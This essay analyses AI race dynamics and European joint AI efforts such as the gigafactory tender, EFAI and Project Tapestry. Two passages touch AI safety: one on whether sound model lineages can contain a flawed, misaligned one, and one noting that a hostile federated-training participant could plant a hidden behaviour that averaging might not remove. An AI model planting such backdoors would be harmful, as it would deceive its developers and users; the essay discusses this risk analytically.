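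National and joint AI projects can conflict because they need the same chips and engineers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, an interview with Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, describes a policy of building sovereign capacity while joining coalitions on particular issues. A country can join coalitions on testing, chips or children's safety without paying for a joint model. Carney's appeal has made a joint project without the United States more plausible, but such a project would add another developer to the race.

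Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI. The June order is a counterexample for the US government. The objection is much stronger for Canada, which could have done nothing to keep Fable online.

### A model of the race

People usually expect a race with fewer developers to be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) tests that intuition with a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

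The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its best response to the others' choices.

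If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s = µ / (e × n)*

When safety is below its maximum of 1, adding teams reduces it, because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

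The calculation changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as *Δ*/*e* without being challenged. Adding teams tends to lower this limit because, when capabilities are random, the top two are usually closer together in a larger field.

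In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risks. A disaster then requires a weak winner, so every team has to be weak. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams can make disaster less likely, because at least one of them will probably be strong.

The table gives the probability of disaster in the hypothetical world of seven developers, calculated from the paper's formulas with maximum enmity (*e* = 1). When *µ* = 2, cutting corners can easily decide the race, and when *µ* = 20, capability usually decides it.

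| Teams | *µ* = 2, nobody knows | *µ* = 2, own capability known | *µ* = 2, all known | *µ* = 20, nobody knows | *µ* = 20, own capability known | *µ* = 20, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (exclusive project, rival stays out) | 33% | 50% | 53% | 0% | 0.08% | 7% |
| 7 (no joint project) | 71% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0.01% | 16% |
| 8 (additional developer) | 75% | 78% | 78% | 0% | 0.01% | 18% |

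These figures illustrate how differently the two kinds of project affect the risk, but they are not forecasts, because the values of *µ* and *e* are arbitrary. When *µ* is 2, merging five teams into one lowers the risk by 22 to 38 percentage points, while adding an eighth team raises it by only three or four.

For every number of teams and both values of *µ* in the table, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. A joint project might therefore encourage corner-cutting if its members and competitors could all see how close the race was. The model doesn't include safety methods that teams could share, so this result isn't evidence against openness about them.

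### What a merger or a trailing newcomer would do

The formulas treat all teams as equally likely to lead, but a new allied laboratory would probably start well behind. If every team can see that it is behind, its entry may not affect the race. Suppose the leader has a capability of 10 and the second team 9.6, with *e* = 1. The gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. A newcomer at 9 doesn't change that risk, but one at 9.8 halves the gap and raises the risk to 80%. In this version of the race, an additional developer therefore adds no risk until it becomes the leader's closest competitor, which is roughly the position its founders would be funding it to reach.

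Unless a merger makes the merged team more capable, it helps only if it removes the closest competitor. If the top two teams merged and the next was at 9.3, the gap would grow to 0.7 and the risk would fall to 30%, even if the merged team was no more capable than the better of the two. If the team at 9.6 belonged to a rival state, merging all the allied teams would not widen the gap unless the merged team became more capable. The closest competitors are currently Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American. A project that included the United States could merge them. To widen the gap, a project without the United States would have to overtake both and pull well ahead.

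The number of teams also matters less if they trust each other more. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (*e* × *n*). Adding an eighth team to a race of seven would therefore leave the risk unchanged if it also reduced enmity from 1 to 0.875.

Merging teams could also raise the risk of disaster if it made the remaining teams more hostile to each other. With *µ* = 2, seven teams with an enmity of 0.4 have a 29% chance of disaster, while three teams with an enmity of 1 have a 33% chance. If China saw a merged Western project as an attempt to dominate the world, the race could become more dangerous even with fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both merging teams and building trust, but an exclusive project among allies might merge teams but reduce trust.

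### Reasons to want several developers

In the model, a team without competitors would choose complete safety and nothing would go wrong, but only because the model treats safety as something a team can choose. A real developer with unlimited time could take every precaution it knew and still miss a serious flaw.

A second developer provides a basis for comparison. When the government objected to Fable, Anthropic could argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same ability, and anyone with access to both models could check. Customers who lost Fable could also switch to a competitor. If one joint project had built every frontier model, there would have been no independent model for comparison and no equivalent replacement during the 18 days.

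How much multiple lineages protect against misaligned AI depends on whether a good system can contain a bad one. Suppose each lineage has a 10% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw, independent of the others. Going from one lineage to three cuts the chance that every frontier system is flawed from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least one is flawed from 10% to 27%. Three lineages are therefore much safer than one if sound systems can detect and stop a flawed one, but considerably more dangerous if a single flawed system can cause a catastrophe before anyone reacts.

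Companies use similar methods, so their flaws aren't independent. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the standard training recipe has a flaw that affects all seven companies. An eighth company using the same recipe would leave that risk at 8%. A laboratory with a different method and an independent 10% chance of a flaw would reduce the chance that all eight were flawed to about 0.8%. Because a new developer intensifies the race by being close to the leader, the safest addition might be one that used unusual methods and stayed somewhat behind. But it would be less able to check the best models, and governments would be reluctant to spend billions on a project that planned to trail the leader.

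Sharing a project among several governments could also make it harder for a leader with authoritarian ambitions to seize control of it. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate this with a deliberately simple calculation. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having such ambitions, and four would have to conspire to seize control, the chance that all four want to is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are unrelated and that all four have a real say. In Forethought's project, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so for those decisions the chance would still be 20%.

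In a reply to the article, Ebenezer Dukakis questioned whether countries would fail independently. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so one political movement could win power in several member countries at once. The project would then have a single point of failure. Dukakis would rather design institutions to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.

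A separate developer is a better safeguard against that kind of failure than another vote on a board, because it still works if the wrong people control the board. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge a related weakness of coalitions, which is that outside states have less leverage over them. Threatening war or withholding chip-making components could force a single country to share its AI, but this is less likely to work against a consortium that has more military power and the whole supply chain. Having fewer adversaries is one reason for the United States to join, but it also leaves fewer states able to stop the project.

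### How much would another developer have to help?

With *µ* = 2, an eighth developer would make up for the extra racing only if it prevented between one in 29 and one in 21 of the disasters that would otherwise happen. With *µ* = 20 and all capabilities known, it would have to prevent one in nine. If seven developers merged into three with *µ* = 2, the loss of independent developers would have to raise the remaining risk by at least 40% before the merger did more harm than good.

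Nobody has measured the quantities behind these figures. The case for a merger depends on how much speed developers gain by cutting corners and how hostile they are to one another. The case for diversity depends on how often separate lineages share a flaw and whether a sound system could stop a flawed one. The political argument relies on a 20% figure that MacAskill and Hadshar chose for illustration. The claim that a trailing laboratory does no harm needs fewer numbers, but it holds only if the leaders know the laboratory is behind and believe it will stay there.

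Some of this is measurable. Researchers could try the same attacks on models from different lineages and count how often the models fail together. Companies know how many weeks their safety tests add to a release, and the US government could ask the leading developers for that figure because it has authority over them.

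## European AI gigafactories: shared computing power without a shared model

European governments have gone furthest with shared computing centres, a kind of joint project that does not create an AI developer. An AI gigafactory is a very large AI computing centre that companies build and own. Public bodies buy computing time there for researchers, start-ups and administrations. The gigafactory does not train its own model, so it can increase the number of frontier developers only if a user gets enough computing time to reach the frontier.

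### From a promise to a call for tenders

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. In Paris the following February, she said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI", which annoyed Hoos and Irgens.

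In April 2025 the Commission and EuroHPC asked who might want to build a gigafactory. By 20 June they had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. After this strong response, the EU raised the number of sites it would fund to seven, as Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports. EU governments extended EuroHPC's mandate to include gigafactories in January 2026, and EuroHPC invited bids on 30 July.

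EuroHPC already shares smaller machines. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists 12 supercomputers in place, 19 AI Factories under way, and 13 "antennas" that extend the factories' free support for start-ups and small companies. A full-size gigafactory must have at least three to four times as much computing power as JUPITER, the most powerful AI Factory.

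### How governments will buy computing time

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invites companies, investors and public bodies to form a consortium, or set up a joint company, and propose a site in an EU country. Together they need average annual turnover above €200 million and recent experience of building and running a data centre of at least 5 megawatts. A finished gigafactory needs 120 or 150 megawatts, at least 24 times that minimum.

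Bidders do not need to have trained a model. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a consortium of the network equipment maker Nokia, the telephone company Telia, the cloud firms Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage maker Skeleton. These are sensible partners for building a data centre, but none is a frontier developer.

EuroHPC evaluates a bid only if the host country promises in writing to pay its part. It then ranks the bids by a score based half on technical quality, finances and expected impact, a quarter on the site's size and services, and a quarter on price. Within those weights, the financial plan counts for 20% of the total and the number of chips for 12.5%.

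The winners sign a contract lasting up to six and a half years, with 18 months to open the site followed by five years of service. EuroHPC signs on behalf of the EU and the countries that share in the purchase. According to the Commission's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), 18 member states had joined this arrangement by the launch, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain but not the Netherlands.

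Governments buy computing time and pay for it in instalments, starting only once the site is open. The consortium finances the buildings, chips and running costs, and sells the rest of the computing time to other customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that EU law also allowed governments to pay directly towards the equipment. EuroHPC chose to buy time instead, which left the risk of delays and cost overruns with investors but gave up any share of the ownership.

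EuroHPC divided the programme into two lots, one for medium-sized sites and one for large ones.

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
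| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

### How much of the money is certain

If all seven sites go ahead, the EU will spend €1 billion on the opening phase and up to €4 billion on the expansion. Member states must at least match this, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors.

Only the funding for the opening phase is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which the EU has yet to adopt. Stan (2026) therefore noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU had committed only about €1 billion. The matching rule doubles that to €2 billion if EuroHPC finds seven acceptable bids.

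A less obvious limit is that the EU may spend no more than 17% of what each site pays for its computing equipment. To use its full €5 billion, the EU would therefore need the consortia to buy this much equipment:

*€5 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €29.4 billion*

That is almost all of the €30 billion the Commission expects from public and private sources together, and the consortia also have to pay for buildings and electricity. Public funding will probably fall well short of €10 billion.

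A site of the minimum size might not qualify for the full €100 million of initial EU funding. The Centre for Future Generations' budget for its European laboratory works out at about €61,000 per GB200 processor, including networks and buildings. By EuroHPC's conversion, the minimum of 25,000 H100 equivalents is about 7,300 GB200s, which would cost about €445 million at that rate. The EU could then spend at most €76 million on the site.

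### The deadline and the awards

In October 2026, after receiving no bids, the Commission moved the deadline for all bids from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and few companies submit a 300-page proposal early.

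The next delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share of the money. It kept the 3 December deadline for large sites. The European AI Forum had warned EuroHPC about the budget problem eight months earlier in a letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), whose footer names two German AI associations. The Forum said many countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets and would struggle to find the money in time.

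EuroHPC has not set a date for the awards and will not release information about them until it has notified the bidders. At the launch, the Commission expected decisions around the start of 2027, about seven weeks after the original deadline. If the same interval applies to the current deadlines, decisions would come in late January for large sites and late March for medium sites.

If the winners signed immediately and used all 18 months, the large sites would open by the end of July 2028 and the medium ones by late September. This is close to the Commission's target of mid-2028, reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The expansion could take up to a year after new EU money becomes available, which will be in 2028 at the earliest, so the sites may not reach full size until 2029.

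### What one developer could obtain

A developer could get time at a gigafactory from a government or buy it from the operator. If member states exactly match the EU's contribution, public purchases can equal at most 34% of the cost of the computing equipment. But the price of computing time must also cover buildings, electricity, staff and profit. If the equipment makes up three-quarters of these costs over five years, governments will get about a quarter of the site's time, or a little more if the operator gives them a bulk discount.

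Developers can't use all of that quarter for training. In the opening phase, 60% of the public time at a large site and 50% at a medium one is for developing and training models. The rest is for ready-made AI services, such as existing models that small companies and public administrations can use without technical staff. EuroHPC can change this mix in later contracts. If it kept the mix at a full-size large site, the public time available for training would come to:

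*100,000 × 25% × 60% = 15,000 H100 equivalents*

The table shows what a developer could do with different shares of that site, assuming the same speed per chip as the earlier estimates. The last column gives the time needed for a training run of 10^26 operations, which is more operations than most of the 2026 Claude models took to train.

| Share of a full-size large site | H100 equivalents | Operations in a year | Time for a run of 10^26 |
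|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 29 days |
| Half the site, bought commercially | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 58 days |
| All public training time | 15,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 6 months |
| A tenth of public training time | 1,500 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5 years |

These times are somewhat optimistic. EuroHPC's conversion includes memory speed and very low-precision arithmetic, so it counts a GB200 processor as 3.44 H100s, while Epoch AI counts it as 2.53. With Epoch AI's figure, a site using only GB200s would take about a third longer.

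How governments divide their computing time matters more than the exact size of the site. One developer with all the public training time could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about half a year, although it would have no time left for experiments. Ten developers with equal shares would each need five years, by which time their models would be obsolete.

EuroHPC's plans let governments ask an operator for a single, undivided block of time to train a large foundation model. The operator only has to make its best efforts to provide the block, and the two sides have to agree on the details. Political agreement would probably be harder to reach than a schedule. The EU would control only about half the public time, so the member states would have to give up theirs as well and then explain to their own start-ups why one company had received all the public time. EuroHPC also scores bids partly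 on how many kinds of European user they would serve, which encourages operators to spread their capacity.

An established company with rich backers could avoid this problem by buying computing time commercially. Half of a full-size large site would cost about $850 million a year at Anthropic's estimated 2024 price, though computing time should be cheaper by 2028. The company would still have only 3% of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it would need much of that for experiments and serving customers.

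### An existing lineage, a new one or neither

The programme is most likely to help existing model lineages. A company like Mistral could use a large block of computing time to keep training its own base models. Unlike the big European laboratory or the *Blueprint*'s shared base model, a gigafactory would not hire away Mistral's engineers or offer Mistral's customers a subsidised alternative. It could therefore keep some smaller developers from being absorbed, even if none of them reached the frontier.

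A group could also start a new line of models, as the Swiss consortium did when it trained its national model on public supercomputers. With 15,000 H100 equivalents, a similar group could train a considerably better model. But it would have no large research programme to keep improving its methods, so it would probably remain well behind the leading companies.

If governments divide the gigafactories' computing time among hundreds of users, as they usually do with public supercomputers, few users will get enough to train a competitive base model. Most will fine-tune other developers' open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Europe would then have more AI products but hardly any new base models of its own.

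The ready-made services could have a similar effect. EuroHPC wants operators to host open-source or commercial models for public users, but its definition of these services doesn't require the models to be European. An operator could meet that definition by running Kimi or an American model on European machines. This would be useful to a small town that wants to translate documents, but the public money would help spread an existing family of models.

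Even if a joint project took over all seven sites, it would be small by frontier standards. At their minimum sizes, the sites would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents after expansion, about a third of OpenAI's total in December 2025. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, which is far from certain, the sites would equal only 1% to 2% of it by the end of 2028.

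### Foreign chips and foreign cloud companies

Each bid must have a European-controlled coordinator that leads the project in practice. EuroHPC defines control broadly, counting special voting rights, board seats and commercial or financial ties as well as majority ownership. Staff in the EU must run the core systems, and the operator may not subcontract those systems to companies outside the EU. Other consortium members can come from any of 64 countries and territories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China.

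The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, had asked for stricter rules in its March letter. It wanted EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud company held a dominant or controlling position. The rule on coordinators meets much of this demand. The Forum also wanted European users to have priority and foreign companies to get computing time only in exceptional cases. EuroHPC rejected this and opened the sites to customers worldwide.

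Large foreign customers, including the big American cloud companies, can run their part of a site outside most of the EU's sovereignty rules. The operator must still screen all users, and a public supervisory body must approve any foreign access agreement that raises concerns about the EU's interests. A cloud company with an approved agreement could serve its own customers on its own terms.

Open Future, a European think tank, expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to be important customers because few other companies buy computing time on such a scale. It cites European Commission research which found that data-centre operators often lease new capacity to these three because their contracts repay the investment faster. That research covers the wider market, since no gigafactory has opened yet. But a gigafactory operator has to sell about three-quarters of its computing time commercially, and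 its banks would much prefer a long contract with a company like Microsoft to letters of interest from dozens of start-ups.

American customers could use the sites to serve existing models or train new ones, which would strengthen the current leaders without adding a developer. Unlike Leicht's "compute-for-access" proposal, EuroHPC's terms allow foreign cloud companies to operate without requiring guaranteed access to frontier models in return. Washington could also order an American company to stop serving some of its European customers, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but European governments could keep using computing time they had bought directly from the operator.

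The chips will be American. EuroHPC's conversion table lists eleven processors, all from Nvidia, AMD or Google. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but these companies can't deliver chips if the US government forbids their export. EuroHPC expects bidders to plan for software under European control within four years of a gigafactory's opening, while European chips are optional.

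### The CERN comparison and the Commission's reply

Hoos and Irgens are right that the gigafactories have little in common with CERN. The gigafactories rely on temporary contracts instead of a treaty, private investors provide most of the money, and there is no joint research staff. The Commission also expects gigafactories in at least seven countries, whereas Hoos and Irgens want a single centre.

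A consortium can spread its machines over several countries, but it must eventually have at least 75,000 H100 equivalents in one place, about three times as many as JUPITER has. That would be plenty for most European users but small for a team that wants to build frontier models. Each of the five campuses in the Centre for Future Generations' plan would have 80,000 GB200 processors, while a large gigafactory that just met the minimum would have about 29,000. EuroHPC also offers extra credit to bids that benefit several countries, which could encourage consortia to add sites for political reasons.

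The Commission argues that Europe depends on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, and that public money alone can't change this. By promising to buy computing time, governments make each site less risky for private investors and get far more capacity built than they could afford themselves. Users can then train and run AI in Europe under European law. The Commission accepts large foreign customers because they bring in early revenue, and expects operators to attract more European customers over time.

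This is a good argument for building data centres, and buying computing time is much cheaper than paying for whole sites. It is less convincing as a plan for European frontier AI, because it assumes developers will appear once the computing power is there. Meta had more computing power than all seven sites would have at their minimum sizes and still struggled to reach the frontier.

The programme could still provide a future joint laboratory with its initial computing power. With all seven sites at full size, governments would hold about 150,000 H100 equivalents, including the time set aside for ready-made services. To give that capacity to a laboratory, they would have to take it from the start-ups, universities and public bodies they had bought it for.

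## Joint labs and shared models now under way

In Paris on 2 December 2026, the day before bids for the large gigafactories were due, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a joint laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It is the closest governments have come to the "CERN for AI" that European researchers have wanted since 2018. Its starting budget is about 3% of what the Centre for Future Generations proposed.

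Several other allied efforts began in 2026, including a pledge by eight companies, a merger between a Canadian and a German developer, and a subsidy programme involving 19 states. Their effect on the number of developers depends on whether they train their own base models, how good those models are, and what happens to earlier national efforts.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes EFAI as an open, non-profit research laboratory that will combine public computing power with private investment. The founders want it to do research that pays off too slowly for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than a university has. They also hope it will keep AI researchers in Europe and lead to new start-ups.

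EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the legal form that ALT-EDIC also uses for its work on European languages. An EDIC needs at least three EU member states. Companies can join too, but the member states keep a majority of the votes however much the companies pay. EFAI's private backers could still threaten to withdraw their funding. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member of the laboratory's advisory committee.

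The Commission still has to approve the consortium and has promised to do so quickly. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start, which leaves four to seven months, compared with the ten that EuroHPC needed. The date is achievable if "start" means having a director, an office and the first few researchers, but a laboratory at that stage would be far from ready to train a large model.

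### What EFAI can afford

The founders say they have more than €1 billion to begin with. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Those partners include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The announcement doesn't specify whether the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, but it probably is, since the governments would otherwise have advertised a total of €1.8 billion.

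Some of the €800 million may not be cash. *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026), which draws on AMD's own account, describes the sum as a combination of budget and technology contributions. AMD could contribute partly in chips or engineers' time, for example, which would be useful but which the laboratory couldn't spend on whatever it needed most.

Spread over five years, the private money comes to €160 million a year. Anthropic now spends more than that on computing every two days. If EFAI paid the average of €500,000 per employee that the Centre for Future Generations had in mind, employing 320 people would use the entire €160 million.

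The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines. At the $1.95 an hour that Anthropic paid in 2024, this would be worth about $975 million in total, so the governments' contribution could be about as valuable as the companies'. The hours provided each year equal a little under half of JUPITER's annual capacity, and other researchers would lose that time unless the countries used new machines.

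The amount of computation in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer uses Nvidia A100 chips, which do roughly a third as many operations per second as an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A GPU-hour on Leonardo therefore provides much less computation than one on JUPITER.

It matters just as much whether the computing hours are all on one machine. If each of the seven countries gave an equal share on its own machine, EFAI would have about 1,600 chips at each site. Even if they were all H100s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take five years at any one site. Splitting the hours this way would suit seven research teams but would be nearly useless for training a single large model.

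### Frontier models or new architectures?

Press reports differ on what EFAI will do. According to Telecompaper, the laboratory will "work on frontier AI models". *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), Le Fil IA's AI-written summary of an article by the French outlet FrenchWeb, says EFAI will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

The official announcement supports the second account. It describes what EFAI will build under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models" and refers to long-term research and future breakthroughs. Telecompaper may have used "frontier" loosely to mean advanced research.

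A world model learns from video or sensor readings to predict what will happen next in a physical scene, such as where a cup will end up if a robot pushes it. Supporters think this kind of prediction will be necessary for capable robots and for planning. This research may not be too long-term for private investors, though. In March 2026, AMI Labs, the Paris start-up of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion to build world models, more than EFAI's private partners have promised.

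EFAI's computing budget is also better suited to research on new architectures than to a race with OpenAI. A year of its computing time would cover either one training run the size of a leading 2026 model, with almost nothing left for experiments, or about 450 runs the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020. The 450 smaller runs would be much more useful to researchers testing whether a new architecture works.

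EFAI should therefore count as a research laboratory, not a frontier developer. It will probably train only small base models of its own, perhaps of a kind that can't do most of what Claude or GPT does. It could become a frontier developer later if one of its architectures turned out to be much more efficient. For example, if a new method got ten times as much from each operation, a tenth of EFAI's yearly hours could match a run of 10^26 operations.

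Such a model would be about as independent a lineage as possible, because it would differ from its competitors in basic design as well as data. But EFAI might not be the one to benefit. Its founders have promised open science, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 150 times as many chips as EFAI's computing hours represent. If EFAI published a better architecture, the leading companies could scale it up first. OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which Google researchers had published in 2017. If every other developer also adopted EFAI's design, frontier models would be no more varied than before.

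Open science normally means publishing methods and results, and often code, but not necessarily the weights of every model. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would stop the release of weights once models became too dangerous, and EFAI will need a similar rule if its research goes well.

### Where this leaves Mistral

The governments present EFAI as an addition to Europe's existing AI companies and start-ups, and their announcement calls for continued support for those firms. This is a statement of intent and does not guarantee Mistral a role or protection. Mistral is still developing models and released one called ML4 in October (Euronews, *What to know about Mistral's new model*, 2026).

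EFAI is less of a threat to Mistral than the larger European proposals. It doesn't plan to offer Mistral's customers a subsidised general-purpose model, and it can't afford to hire thousands of people. It could still attract a few of Mistral's best researchers, especially those who want to publish more. The greater danger is probably that governments, having paid for a laboratory, will consider their duty to European AI done and be slower to buy from Mistral or give it computing time.

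### The pledge by eight companies

Mistral did join seven other large European companies, including Airbus, BMW and ASML, in promising at the same summit to work together on AI projects. French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten presented the initiative. Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" than to speed up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

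Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) puts the possible gains at up to €150 billion a year, more than twice Airbus's 2024 revenue. That figure is what the projects might eventually generate, not committed spending. Le Fil IA also lists a report on eight European groups that signed a declaration about designing their own AI chips, without announcing a sum, which appears to be the same pledge.

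European chips would make Mistral, EFAI and the gigafactories less dependent on American suppliers, but a competitive chip takes years to design, and Taiwan's TSMC would probably have to manufacture it.

Airbus is a signatory, which invites comparison with the Airbus consortium, but the eight companies have pooled much less than the consortium's founders did. They share a list of projects and have publicly promised to cooperate, but each keeps its own staff, technology and customers.

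There is also less to merge than there was with Airbus, which brought together companies that built aircraft. BMW and ASML don't compete with Mistral to build general-purpose models, but are possible customers, investors and suppliers of industrial data. The pledge is closer to Leicht's industrial partnerships, with a French developer instead of an American one. Caffarra's warning about manufacturers that can no longer switch would still apply, although Washington couldn't withdraw Mistral's models as it withdrew Anthropic's.

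ASML's investment in Mistral a year earlier is a better example of pooling. In September 2025 ASML paid €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. That sum is more than all of EFAI's private partners together have promised the new laboratory over five years. The investment supported an existing line of models, and the pledge will do the same if it brings Mistral orders from seven large companies.

### A research network, and what CERN does with AI

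A second laboratory with a similar name, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), is instead a virtual institute with research centres in 17 countries. In November it won the Commission's competition for a pilot under RAISE, an EU scheme for AI in science, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). Sankowski's institute, IDEAS, is the only Polish partner, so he is connected to both new laboratories.

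ELAI lets researchers collaborate without moving, which is what the Commission's scientific advisers wanted and roughly the opposite of what Hoos and Irgens want. It can support good work on algorithms and testing, but it has no obvious way to produce a frontier model because its researchers and computers remain in separate institutions under their own directors.

The real CERN uses AI as a scientific tool. Its Large Hadron Collider produces up to a billion particle collisions a second, far more than anyone could store, and physicists use machine learning to help decide which ones to keep and to analyse them afterwards. CERN is also working with Mistral on an AI model for physics. Although it has a large staff of engineers, decades of computing experience and generous members, CERN has not tried to become an AI developer itself for this project. The collaboration gives Mistral an unusually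 demanding user.

### Project Tapestry

In Project Tapestry, institutions in different countries would train one shared base model, and each country would then make its own version of it. A Japanese version and a Swiss one, for example, might differ in their languages, their knowledge of local law and their rules about what to refuse. The project belongs to the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and research institutes that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023.

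To avoid the constant exchange of results that slows down training across distant sites, developers usually let each site work alone for a while:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for several hundred steps on its own data.
3. The sites send one another the changes in their weights, but not the data.
4. They average the changes, update the shared model and start again.

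If *θ* stands for the shared weights and *θ₁* to *θₖ* for the copies at *k* sites, the simplest form of the update is:

*new θ = θ + η × average of (θ₁ − θ, …, θₖ − θ)*

Here *η* controls how far the shared model moves each time. Exchanging weights less often greatly reduces network traffic. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange everything after each one, every site has to send 160 gigabits per second. If they exchange only every 500 steps, each site sends an average of 0.32 gigabits per second, which an ordinary research network can handle.

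Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training on small models while communicating 500 times less. A year later the start-up Prime Intellect used the approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1,700 times fewer than 10^26. These experiments show that institutions can train a model together, but not that doing so would be competitive at the frontier, where a small loss of efficiency costs a lot of money.

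Like other kinds of federated learning, this would let hospitals and national archives contribute without handing over their records. The records wouldn't be fully protected, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can reproduce them. Participants would also have to trust one another, since a careless or hostile one could train a hidden behaviour into its copy of the model, and averaging the copies might not remove it.

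Tapestry's possible partners include AMD, CERN and the two Swiss federal universities that helped build Switzerland's national model, all founding members of the AI Alliance. But membership of the alliance doesn't oblige anyone to give Tapestry chips, and Tapestry has no frontier model so far. To build one, members would have to reserve large amounts of computing power for the same months and agree on who chooses the data, who can stop the run and who pays for the next base model. Independent institutions may need a separate contract for each of these decisions, which a single company can settle in a meeting.

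### Many national versions, one lineage

Tapestry's effect on the number of independent lineages depends on how many of its members already train their own base models. Suppose five countries take part, two of which train their own base models while three fine-tune American or Chinese open weights. If all five switch to Tapestry, two independent lineages end and one begins, so the world has one fewer, even though five governments still have a national model. If none of the five had been training a base model, the world would gain a lineage, and all five would have more say over the model they depended on.

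The Swiss line of models could end, for example, because its developers could reasonably decide that a much stronger shared model was a better use of public money. If Tapestry succeeds, it could replace most small countries' base models in this way without asking any country to end its own project.

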